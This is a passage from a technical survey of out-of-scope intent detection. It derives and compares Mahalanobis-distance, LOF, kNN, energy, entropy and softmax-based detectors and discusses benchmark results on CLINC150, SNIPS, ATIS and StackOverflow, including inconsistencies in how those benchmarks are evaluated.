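*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* offers a compromise. It uses a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only the variance of each feature and ignores correlations. Each intent has several centres instead of one mean, and each centre c has its own radius r. The score is the smallest ratio d(h, c) / r over all centres, and the detector rejects a sentence when the score exceeds 1. A radius per centre can correct for tight and loose classes without a separate covariance matrix for each class. If the radius in the worked example were the distance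 from the mean to the farthest training point, 1.5 for class A and 0.15 for class B, the point at 4 would score 1.67 and the point at 10.9 would score 5.

### Why the density can flag outliers and the class probabilities cannot

A Gaussian model can also classify. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given h is the density of h under c times the share of sentences π_c that belong to c, divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. Lee and colleagues set out what this gives when the covariance is shared. Expanding the squared distance produces three terms:

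d_c(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2 μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, does not depend on the class. It appears as the same factor in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / (sum of exp(w_k · h + b_k) over all classes k)

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. This is exactly the form of a softmax layer, whose logits are also weighted sums of the features plus a constant. With a separate covariance for each class, the first term would be hᵀΣ_c⁻¹h, which does not cancel, and the logits would contain squares of the features. Strictly, the name GDA covers both cases, and the one with a shared covariance is called linear discriminant analysis.

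An outlier detector needs the cancelled term, which grows as h moves out in any direction, whichever class is nearest. Without it, the class probabilities only compare the classes with each other. In the worked example, these probabilities are nearly equal only around 5.8, halfway between the two means. At 4, the probability of class A is already within about one part in 70 billion of 1. A point at 100 resembles nothing in the training data, yet its probability of belonging to class B is even closer to 1. Its Mahalanobis distance is about 12,800, so any sensible threshold on the density rejects it. A detector based on class probabilities, such as MSP, can therefore catch sentences that fall between known intents but misses those that lie far beyond one of them.

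Lee and colleagues also argued that, because the Gaussian model leads to a softmax, the features of a network trained with a softmax "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution in each class. This inference is weak because many non-Gaussian models lead to the same softmax. Multiplying every class density by the same function of h, for example, leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Training on labels optimizes those probabilities and does not directly constrain the density.

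The experimental support is better, though limited. Classifying images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on three image collections. This shows that the class means and shared covariance preserve the information the network uses to tell the classes apart, but not that the density is accurate in regions without training data, where unknown inputs fall.

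The plain Mahalanobis score did moderately well as a detector. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the unknown inputs. The score's AUROC was 93.9 percent, against 89.9 for MSP. Two additions raised it to 99.1. One changes the pixels of each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and the other combines scores from several layers of the network, with weights that a small model learns from validation data. Xu and colleagues and Podolskiy and colleagues used neither addition for intents, and words cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can. The 93.9 is therefore the fairer guide to the method that text classifiers use.

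### Which directions carry the signal

The Mahalanobis distance has an equivalent form that shows where a high score comes from. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the class-centred training data vary most, then the next most, and so on. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th direction and y_i the length of h − μ_c in that direction. Then

d_c(h) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_m²/λ_m

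Directions with little variance have a small λ_i, so a small deviation along them adds a lot to the score.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used this form to explain why the detector worked even though they regarded its assumption of a shared covariance as unreasonable. Their reason was that softmax layers separate classes largely by angle, so the features of each class spread outwards from the origin in a different direction and can hardly have the same covariance.

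To find out why, they defined the partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up only some of the terms:

d_S(h) = sum of y_i²/λ_i over the directions i in a chosen set S

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a network with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as the unknown inputs. A simple classifier that used only the nine strongest components was 94.1 percent accurate, the same as one that used all 512, while one that used the other 503 was only 20.5 percent accurate. But those 503 components were better for detecting unknown inputs. The partial distance over them had an AUROC of 94.1 percent, slightly above the full distance, compared with 88.1 percent for the first nine. They concluded that the detector relies on directions that the classifier barely uses. Unknown images vary much more along these directions than known images do.

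If the class information matters so little, the class means may be unnecessary. The marginal Mahalanobis distance fits a single normal distribution to all the training data, with the overall mean μ₀ and the overall covariance Σ₀, and ignores the labels:

d₀(h) = (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

The marginal distance scored 93.9 percent on the same test, matching the class-based version. It suits data without labels, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that it loses less performance than the original when training data are scarce. Its weakness is that it can give a low score to an input that belongs to no class. In the worked example, the overall mean of 5.825 lies in the middle of the empty gap between the two classes, yet its marginal distance is 0, the lowest possible. This matters less with hundreds of features, provided that unknown inputs also deviate along directions in which no class varies.

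Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents of CLINC150 and found that the class means were nearly equal in length and almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0. Sentences lay close to their own class means, so the known data took up roughly 150 of the available directions. When the researchers plotted each term y_i²/λ_i for the test sentences, unknown sentences stood out in the components past the 150th. The same plot for RoBERTa without fine-tuning showed almost no difference between known and unknown sentences.

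### Subtracting the background

The leftover directions can also make unknown sentences harder to detect. If the features followed a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, each direction would add 1 on average to a known sentence's score, so a typical score would be around 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If an unknown sentence differs from the known intents in only a few directions, those differences have to be large enough to stand out from that variation.

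In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that the method often fails on unknown inputs that resemble the known classes because features that don't separate the two still add to the score. They simulated data with 1,024 features. Two known classes differ only in the first feature, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Unknown points are centred on −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to their scores. The other 1,023 features are noise, distributed identically for known and unknown points, but they add about 1,023 to every score, give or take 45. The AUROC was only 83.1 percent, although the first feature alone completely separates known from unknown points.

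Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the marginal distance from the class distance:

d_rel(h) = the smallest d_c(h) over all known intents c, minus d₀(h)

In the noise features, the class distributions and the overall distribution are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the first feature they differ, because the overall distribution is wide enough to cover both classes. On the simulated data, the relative distance reached an AUROC of 100 percent. In terms of probability, the score is a likelihood ratio that compares how well h fits the best class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. It has no settings to tune.

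On real data the benefit depended on whether the network had been fine-tuned. Ren and colleagues tested BERT on CLINC150 with its collected unknown sentences:

| AUROC on CLINC150, percent | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT fine-tuned on the 150 intents | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most features that do not help distinguish classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to subtract. Results on images fit this. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared many pretrained image models and found that the relative distance helped most where the model had not been fine-tuned on the known classes. For intents, the plain distance is enough once the encoder has been fine-tuned, and the relative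 distance is the safer choice for an encoder used without fine-tuning.

The relative Mahalanobis distance can still be needed after fine-tuning. On a collection of bacterial DNA sequences, the plain distance had an AUROC of 55.9 percent after fine-tuning, little better than guessing, while the relative distance reached 72.0 percent. The plain distance was also unstable when a smaller network was trained on the same sequences. Its AUROC rose to 66.2 percent and then fell to 53.1 percent, even though the classifier kept improving.

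Ren and colleagues and Kamoi and Kobayashi seem to disagree about which directions matter. When Ren and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, the strongest components were the most useful. The partial distance was best with the top 76 components, at 79.7 percent, and leaving out the top components made it worse. The marginal distance fell to 52.9 percent. The choice of data may explain the disagreement, because house numbers look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday objects and animals. A very different input can disturb directions that no class uses, while one that resembles the known classes may differ from them only along directions that the classes use. Janiak and colleagues also found that the useful components vary between networks. Some networks needed only a few components to detect unknown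 images well, others needed most of them, and one got its best result mostly from the low-variance components. A fixed rule for which components to keep is therefore risky. Using all of them, with the background subtracted if necessary, avoids having to choose.

### Mahalanobis against Euclidean distance on intents

Experiments by Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that the covariance matrix is worth estimating. They compared Euclidean distance with four versions of the Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 and SNIPS: the original, the marginal, the partial, and a partial version of the marginal. All four performed similarly and beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin. The researchers attributed the gap to Euclidean distance ignoring correlations between features.

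Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They extracted features with an LSTM and reported the open F1 at three known-class ratios on four data sets. The Mahalanobis distance scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by more than one point in only two. Both were on SNIPS, where it scored 89.2 against 85.6 with a quarter of the intents known, and 87.4 against 85.6 with half known.

Both exceptions were on ATIS, the flight-booking data. Euclidean distance scored 75.4 and Mahalanobis 72.8 with half the intents known, and 43.7 and 42.1 with three quarters known. Xu and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is class imbalance, because most ATIS sentences are ordinary flight requests and the shared covariance weights each class by its number of sentences. When the "flight" intent is among the known ones, the matrix mainly reflects how flight requests vary and may fit the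 small intents poorly.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the size of the gap. Xu and colleagues trained their network with a loss that scales features to length 1 and pushes classes apart by a fixed margin, which may leave clusters so round that a covariance matrix has little to correct. A later section covers how much such training changes the detectors. Xu and colleagues also measured F1 after applying a threshold, while Podolskiy and colleagues used a threshold-free measure. The covariance matrix seems to help most with a fine-tuned transformer, and it takes little computation when there is enough training data.

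### How well do real features fit an ellipsoid?

All points at the same Mahalanobis distance from a class mean form an ellipsoid, and a shared covariance gives every class an ellipsoid of the same shape and size. Several groups have tested whether real features are distributed this way, mostly in image classifiers.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that feature vectors often violate the Mahalanobis detector's assumption that each class is normally distributed with the same covariance. On an image model called SwinV2, the detector accepted 58.2 percent of unknown images, compared with 31.3 percent on a similar model that was slightly less accurate as a classifier. Nearly all vectors from a high-dimensional normal distribution should have about the same length, but in SwinV2 the lengths varied strongly both within and between classes, with many more extreme values than a normal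 distribution would produce. The class covariances also differed. On a scale where 0 means that every class has exactly the shared covariance, SwinV2 scored 0.26 and the other model 0.05.

These differences in length distorted the outlier score. Images with longer feature vectors got higher scores, whether or not the images came from known classes. Plain black or single-colour images should be easy to reject, but they often produce short vectors, so the detector missed them.

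Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

h → h / ‖h‖

For SwinV2 this reduced the covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12, and detection improved consistently across 44 image models. Janiak and colleagues generalised the step to h / ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. They choose β for each model using only the known data, by estimating how many directions the data locally occupy and how quickly the within-class variance falls from one component to the next, then picking the β that minimises the product of the two. This typically did better than fixing β at 0 or 1.

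These two studies did not test either refinement on text. The class means in fine-tuned RoBERTa have nearly equal lengths, which suggests that intent features may need less correction than SwinV2's, but Podolskiy and colleagues did not report how much the lengths of individual sentences' feature vectors vary.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) takes a more radical approach and replaces the ellipsoid with boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues argue that features in deep networks may not be Gaussian with comparable covariances, and they cite earlier evaluations in which Mahalanobis scores proved brittle. They regard kNN distance as the opposite extreme, flexible but dependent on a stored reference set that grows with the data. Their method lies between the two. It splits each class into clusters and defines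 a box for each cluster by the smallest and largest value of every feature. The simplest version of the score counts how many features of a new input fall outside the box of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. They, too, evaluated their method only on images.

The most direct test of the Gaussian assumption on text comes from Colombo and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative of BERT on sentiment, topic and question-type data, and used other text collections as the unknown inputs. They replaced the Mahalanobis distance with a data depth, which measures how central a point is without assuming that the class has a particular shape. The method projects the new text and the training texts of its predicted class onto many random directions. For each direction, it computes the share of training texts on either side of the new one and keeps the smaller share.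 The depth is the average of these smaller shares, which is close to one half for a text in the middle of its class and close to 0 for a text outside it.

The depth score reached an average AUROC of 97.0 percent on feature vectors averaged over all layers of the network, against 93.8 for the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. Much of this gain came from the additional layers, since the depth score reached only 92.6 on the last layer alone. The Mahalanobis distance dropped to 81.2 on the layer average, and Colombo and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption may be too strong for averaged layers. The ranking also varied with the task. The depth score led by 93.8 to 86.3 on movie-review sentiment (SST2), while the Mahalanobis distance led by 99.0 to 97.6 on question types.

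## Which detector does best on intent benchmarks?

In most direct comparisons on intent data, Mahalanobis distance beats LOF, and both beat plain MSP. kNN distance beat all three in the one experiment below that includes it. But the margins range from a tenth of a point to tens of points, and several experiments reverse the order. Most of the tests date from 2019 to 2022 and used encoders that are small by current standards, so they are a better guide to how the detectors compare than to the accuracy to expect today.

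### Mahalanobis distance against LOF

Xu and colleagues ran this comparison in 2020 on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads each sentence forwards and backwards. They trained it with a margin loss, which pushes the classes apart. For each known-class ratio, they averaged the open F1 over ten fresh draws of the known intents.

| Open F1 | LOF, 25% known | Mahalanobis, 25% | LOF, 50% | Mahalanobis, 50% | LOF, 75% | Mahalanobis, 75% |
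|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 79.2 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| ATIS | 68.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| CLINC150 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| CLINC150, unbalanced | 88.7 | 91.5 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

Mahalanobis distance did best in all twelve comparisons. With a quarter of the intents known, it led by ten points on SNIPS and by a tenth of a point on CLINC150. The gap was wider again on the unbalanced version of CLINC150, in which some intents have fewer training sentences than others.

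The large gaps between LOF and Mahalanobis distance on SNIPS and ATIS deserve less weight than the small ones on CLINC150. Xu and colleagues report 30 baseline figures for MSP, DOC and LOF on SNIPS and ATIS, and 29 of them match, to the decimal, those Lin and Xu published a year earlier. The exception is LOF on ATIS, where 69.6 became 68.6. Xu and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the old figures. If so, LOF and Mahalanobis distance ran on separately trained networks and perhaps on different draws of known intents, which matter a great deal on SNIPS. Lin and Xu did not use CLINC150, so Xu and colleagues had to run LOF on it themselves, and the two detectors scored closest on that dataset.

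### Mahalanobis distance against MSP

Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance with MSP on several encoders but did not test LOF. The table gives AUROC averaged over ten runs for RoBERTa and a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design that scans short windows of words.

| AUROC, percent | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
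| CLINC150 | 97.1 ± 0.6 | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 95.2 ± 0.2 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 98.1 ± 0.2 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 93.7 ± 2.3 | 87.1 ± 9.4 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance did best on every data set. Its lead over maximum softmax probability (MSP) matters in use, though it looks small because both scores are near the maximum. To catch 95 percent of the unknown sentences in CLINC150, MSP has to reject 11.6 percent of the known ones, and Mahalanobis distance 6.8 percent.

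With the CNN, the order reverses on SNIPS. Mahalanobis distance scored 87.1, 6.6 points below MSP on the same network. It even scored below MSP on a bag-of-words model, which only counts words and reached 92.4. Podolskiy and colleagues conclude that training on the known intents does not always give a network informative features. The spread of 9.4 across runs suggests that the detector failed badly on some draws of hidden intents and did well on others. If that spread is a standard deviation, the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 3 points, so the 6.6-point gap is only suggestive.

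The geometry of the features does not fully explain the flip. On SNIPS, the class means have an average cosine similarity of 0.15 in the CNN and −0.16 in RoBERTa. But the CNN's class means are even more similar on CLINC150, at 0.35, and Mahalanobis distance beat MSP there.

In this study, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. On CLINC150, replacing the CNN with RoBERTa added about 3 points to either detector's score, while replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance added little more than 1 point on either encoder. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, worsened MSP's results but left those of Mahalanobis distance about the same, so Mahalanobis distance is useful to anyone who needs a small, fast encoder.

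### Ten rivals on one BERT

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They tested their new method, DA-ADB, and ten others on the same BERT model, with every layer frozen except the last, and averaged ten runs at each known-class ratio. The ten included their earlier method, adaptive decision boundary (ADB), which draws a sphere around each class mean and rejects any sentence outside the sphere of its nearest class. ADB uses Euclidean distance and learns a separate radius for each class from the training data after the classifier is trained, as described in the section on thresholds. DA-ADB adds a training step for the features.

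The first three columns below give F1 averaged over the known intents and the unknown class, and the last column gives open F1. Every figure is the mean over the three known-class ratios.

| Method | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | StackOverflow, open F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, cut-off 0.5 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 25.5 |
| LOF | 74.4 | 83.1 | 54.6 | 5.9 |
| DOC | 75.9 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 66.3 |
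| MDF | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| ADB | 79.7 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| DA-ADB | 80.6 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 |

MDF is the only method in the table built on Mahalanobis distance, but its poor results are weak evidence about the plain Mahalanobis detector of Xu and colleagues, which the comparison omits. MDF computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of BERT and feeds the distances to a one-class support vector machine, a separate model that learns a boundary around the known data. Its results also vary widely with the known-class ratio, again because of thresholds.

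On CLINC150, LOF came within about a point of ADB. With a quarter of the intents known, LOF scored 78.1 and ADB 78.2.

#### LOF's collapse on StackOverflow

On StackOverflow, LOF did worse than MSP, with open F1 scores of 7.1, 5.2 and 5.2 at the three known-class ratios. The score of 7.1, with a quarter of the classes known, means that LOF caught only about 4 percent of the unknown titles. Its overall accuracy of 25.0 percent fits this, because known titles make up a quarter of the test set at that ratio, so a system that never rejects anything can get at most 25 percent right.

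The features probably did not cause LOF's poor result. ADB trains its classifier with the ordinary softmax loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not state the loss for the LOF row, but they list LOF with a margin loss as a separate method, so the plain row almost certainly uses softmax too. In that case LOF and ADB used features from the same BERT, trained in the same way. Euclidean distance with one radius per class separated the unknown titles well on those features, with an open F1 of 84.3. The problem must then lie in LOF's density comparison or its cut-off.

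Zhang, Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suppose that technical question titles are hard to tell apart and that existing methods lack discriminative features and boundaries. The boundaries may well be the reason, but the features can explain little, because ADB scores within two points of DA-ADB without its special training.

A far too lenient cut-off could plausibly explain LOF's poor result. In high dimensions, LOF values can crowd together near 1, and a fixed cut-off then accepts nearly everything. ADB avoids this by fitting each radius to the distances in the training data. The study reports only accuracy and F1, and separating the effect of the cut-off from that of the density comparison would take a threshold-free measure such as AUROC.

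LOF does not always collapse on these titles. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, also ran LOF on a BERT trained with softmax, over ten runs. On StackOverflow, LOF beat MSP at all three ratios, with open F1 scores of 45.5, 56.8 and 54.1 against 22.6, 35.2 and 41.7. The two studies used the same split of the data but built the feature vector differently. Zhan and colleagues took BERT's output at a special classification token, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues averaged the outputs for all tokens and passed the average through one more layer. Such differences can change how densely the training points lie around one another, which is all that LOF depends on.

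### kNN distance, energy and entropy

Four papers from an overlapping group of researchers in Beijing come closest to comparing many scores on identical features. All four use a bidirectional LSTM trained on all 150 intents of CLINC150, and a test set of 4,500 sentences with known intents and 1,000 of the collected sentences with unknown intents. *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2021) tests MSP, LOF and GDA. *UniNL* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds kNN distance. Both papers report averages over five runs.

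The other two papers add scores that need only the classifier's outputs. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, proposed the energy score for this task. It combines all the logits z₁, …, z_K into one number:

d = −T × log( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T) )

T is a temperature, which developers often set to 1. Unlike softmax, energy reflects how large the logits are overall. MSP gives the same score to the earlier pair of sentences, which have logits 4, 1, 0 and −6, −9, −10. With T = 1, their energies are −4.07 and 5.93, so the sentence that matches none of the intents gets the much higher outlier score.

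In *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022), Wu, Zeng and colleagues used the entropy of the class probabilities:

d = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many intents. Suppose two sentences each have a top probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if the rest goes to a single other intent, and 3.20 if it is spread evenly over the other 149. MSP gives both sentences the same score, although a request that could fit either of two known intents is more ordinary than one that slightly resembles all of them.

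| Open F1 on CLINC150 | Zeng and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, energy paper | Wu and colleagues, entropy paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 34.9 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| LOF | 58.8 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| GDA with Mahalanobis distance | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Entropy | – | – | – | 68.1 |
| Energy | – | – | 69.6 | – |
| kNN distance | – | 72.3 | – | – |

The order is the same in every column, but the columns are not four independent tests. Zeng and colleagues reported LOF and GDA twice, once with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and once with a margin loss. Mou and colleagues' figures for the two detectors match the cross-entropy results to two decimal places, and those in both papers by Wu and colleagues match the margin-loss results. GDA's lead over LOF therefore comes from one set of experiments. In the entropy paper, the entropy score came from a network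 trained with cross-entropy, so it used different features from the GDA row. This has little effect on the comparison, because the margin loss had raised GDA by only half a point.

Energy, entropy and kNN distance all beat GDA both at catching unknown sentences and at keeping the classifier accurate on known ones. Mou and colleagues' kNN distance caught 67.0 percent of the unknown sentences and left the classifier with 90.3 percent accuracy on the known ones, compared with 63.7 and 86.3 percent for GDA. Moving GDA's threshold would improve one of its figures only at the expense of the other, so no threshold would let it match any of the three on both.

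Mou and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1, as Sun and colleagues had done for images, and averaged the distances to the five nearest training sentences. The number of neighbours made little difference. With half as many training sentences, kNN distance still scored highest, with 66.7 against 61.1 for GDA, 53.9 for LOF and 52.0 for MSP. This is good evidence for kNN distance, but it comes from one data set and from the people who proposed the method.

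On the whole test set of 5,500 sentences, LOF took 104.6 seconds, GDA 6.5 and kNN distance 0.46. LOF and kNN distance both need one neighbour search per sentence, so most of the difference must come from the software or from including fitting time. The kNN time shows that searching 15,000 sentences for neighbours is fast enough to be practical.

In their entropy paper, Wu and colleagues also improved MSP without retraining. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. They left it on at test time, ran each sentence through the network repeatedly, and averaged the results. An unknown sentence tends to get a confident label on each pass, but the label changes between passes, so the average is less confident. MSP's score rose from 50.1 to 66.8 with ten passes, and to 70.1 with 100 passes, which is above GDA. Ten passes added 0.4 percent to the running time.

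Newer work has not settled the ranking. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares several versions of Mahalanobis distance with energy, MSP and a score based on gradient size. It uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 20 repetitions, each with a new training sample. However, it leaves out LOF and kNN distance and concerns training with few examples per intent.

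### Why the rankings disagree

#### Two meanings of the same F1

The most striking disagreement is over the MSP baseline. Lin and Xu tested it on SNIPS with a cut-off of 0.5 and half the intents known, and got 6.2. With the same setup, Fan, Yan and colleagues got 80.6 in *Unknown Intent Detection Using Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020). Both groups averaged ten runs and reported what both call the macro F1 of unknown intent detection.

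With a quarter of the intents known, Lin and Xu got 0.0 and Fan and colleagues got 55.4, which shows that the two groups averaged over different classes. MSP with this cut-off rejects nothing when only two intents are known, so Lin and Xu's figure is the F1 of the unknown class alone. Fan and colleagues also require the system to label the known intents correctly, and their 55.4 must come from those intents.

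The paper does not list the classes in its average, but the score of 55.4 suggests that the average covers only the known intents, at least when two intents are known and five are hidden. Suppose all seven have equally many test sentences and the system rejects nothing. Even a system that classifies every known-intent sentence correctly could then score at most 43 with the unknown class as a third class in the average, and at most 64 without it.

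Differences in the encoder and the test split may account for part of the gap at 50 percent known, but Fan and colleagues' measure is dominated by known intents and so barely reflects the quality of a detector. At that ratio, the six methods they tested all score between 79.6 and 81.9 on SNIPS, while Lin and Xu's five range from 6.2 to 84.1. On Fan and colleagues' measure, MSP even beats LOF on softmax features at all three ratios, on SNIPS and a Chinese dialogue corpus with 30 intents.

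Both Zhang, Xu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues average F1 over all the known intents plus the unknown class, which dilutes the detection score in another way. With 75 percent of StackOverflow's intents known, there are 15 known classes and one unknown class, so the unknown class makes up a sixteenth of the average. LOF had an F1 of 5.2 on that class but still had an overall F1 of 71.9. Reporting open F1 and known F1 separately makes poor detection much easier to see.

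#### The cut-off for MSP

MSP scores in the CLINC150 table range from 34.9 to 54.9, although the data and the type of network are the same. Zeng and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, while Mou and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 on known intents in the validation set. The tuned cut-off reduced GDA's lead over MSP from 30 points to 10. On the version with half as many training sentences, MSP rose from 22.8 to 52.0.

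Almost any detector looks good against MSP with a fixed cut-off. Lin and Xu, Xu and colleagues, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues all gave MSP a cut-off of 0.5, so their MSP results mainly reflect that choice. Podolskiy and colleagues report AUROC, which needs no cut-off, and the gap between MSP and Mahalanobis distance is only one or two points on a good encoder. The same detector, with the same ability to separate known from unknown sentences, may therefore score 30 points above MSP in one paper and 1 point above it in another.

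#### The share of unknown sentences

Open F1 also depends on how many test sentences are unknown. If the share is p, a rule that rejects every sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

open F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On SNIPS with two of seven intents known, 5/7 of the test sentences are unknown, and a rule that rejects every sentence scores 83.3. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, LOF scores lower than this rule, at 79.2, and Mahalanobis distance scores higher, at 89.2. On CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known, the rule scores about 86, so LOF's 91.3 and Mahalanobis distance's 91.4 are modest improvements. When all 150 intents are known and 1,000 of the 5,500 test sentences are unknown, the rule scores only 31. GDA's 65.2 in that setup is therefore a larger improvement over the rule than Mahalanobis distance's 91.4, despite being a much lower score.

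By the same calculation, rejecting everything on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known gives an open F1 of 86. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an open F1 of 85.1 for ADB and 86.6 for DA-ADB. The advantage of both detectors over rejecting everything is that they still label the known intents.

#### Different measures on the same scores

Which detector does best can depend on where the threshold is set, even with the same classifier and dataset. With the CNN on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP, 95.2 against 94.1. It also rejected fewer known sentences when the threshold had to catch 95 percent of unknown ones, 16.4 percent against 26.4. But when the threshold had to accept 95 percent of known sentences, MSP let through fewer unknown ones, 24.4 percent against 27.8. These results favor MSP if accepting known requests is the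 priority, and Mahalanobis distance if catching unknown ones is.

#### Clerical errors

Copying baseline scores also copies their errors. The ATIS figure that changed from 69.6 to 68.6 is one example. In another, Zhan and colleagues report an overall F1 of 51.2 for MSP on CLINC150 at both 25 and 50 percent known intents. Their scores for the known intents rise from 50.6 to 68.0 between those ratios, so the second 51.2 must be an error. The correct value would be about 68.

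### Who beat whom

Each row below compares two detectors on the same encoder and measure. "F1, all classes" is the average F1 over the known intents and the unknown class, and "mean of ratios" is the average over the settings where 25, 50 and 75 percent of intents are known.

| Winner and loser | Scores | Encoder | Data | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis over LOF | 89.2 to 79.2 | LSTM, margin loss | SNIPS, 25% known | Open F1 | Xu and colleagues |
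| Mahalanobis over LOF | 91.4 to 91.3 | LSTM, margin loss | CLINC150, 25% known | Open F1 | Xu and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis over LOF | 65.2 to 58.8 | LSTM | CLINC150, all known | Open F1 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 98.4 to 97.1 | RoBERTa | CLINC150, all known | AUROC | Podolskiy and colleagues |
| MSP over Mahalanobis | 93.7 to 87.1 | CNN | SNIPS, 75% known | AUROC | Podolskiy and colleagues |
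| kNN distance over Mahalanobis | 72.3 to 65.2 | LSTM | CLINC150, all known | Open F1 | Mou and colleagues |
| Energy over Mahalanobis | 69.6 to 65.8 | LSTM | CLINC150, all known | Open F1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Entropy over Mahalanobis | 68.1 to 65.8 | LSTM | CLINC150, all known | Open F1 | Wu and colleagues |
| ADB over LOF | 84.1 to 83.1 | BERT, last layer trained | CLINC150, mean of ratios | F1, all classes | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
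| ADB over LOF | 83.8 to 54.6 | BERT, last layer trained | StackOverflow, mean of ratios | F1, all classes | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| MSP over LOF | 59.6 to 54.6 | BERT, last layer trained | StackOverflow, mean of ratios | F1, all classes | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| LOF over MSP | 68.3 to 62.1 | BERT | StackOverflow, mean of ratios | F1, all classes | Zhan and colleagues |
| MSP over LOF | 80.6 to 80.4 | LSTM with attention | SNIPS, 50% known | F1, includes known intents | Fan and colleagues |

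## How much depends on how the classifier was trained?

These detectors compute their scores from the classifier's features or outputs, so their success depends on its training. Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained encoder further on the known intents, makes the largest difference. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known sentences. The detector wrongly accepted 12.3 percent of unknown sentences when it used fine-tuned RoBERTa features, and 73.3 percent when it used features from RoBERTa without fine-tuning. When the unknown text differs in style from the known text, the features without fine-tuning work better. Training losses designed for detection have had smaller and less consistent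 effects.

### What fine-tuning does to the features

Podolskiy and colleagues attributed the success of the Mahalanobis distance to the geometry of the features. They measured the cosine similarity between class means (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles), the length of the class means, and how closely each sentence's vector aligned with its class mean.

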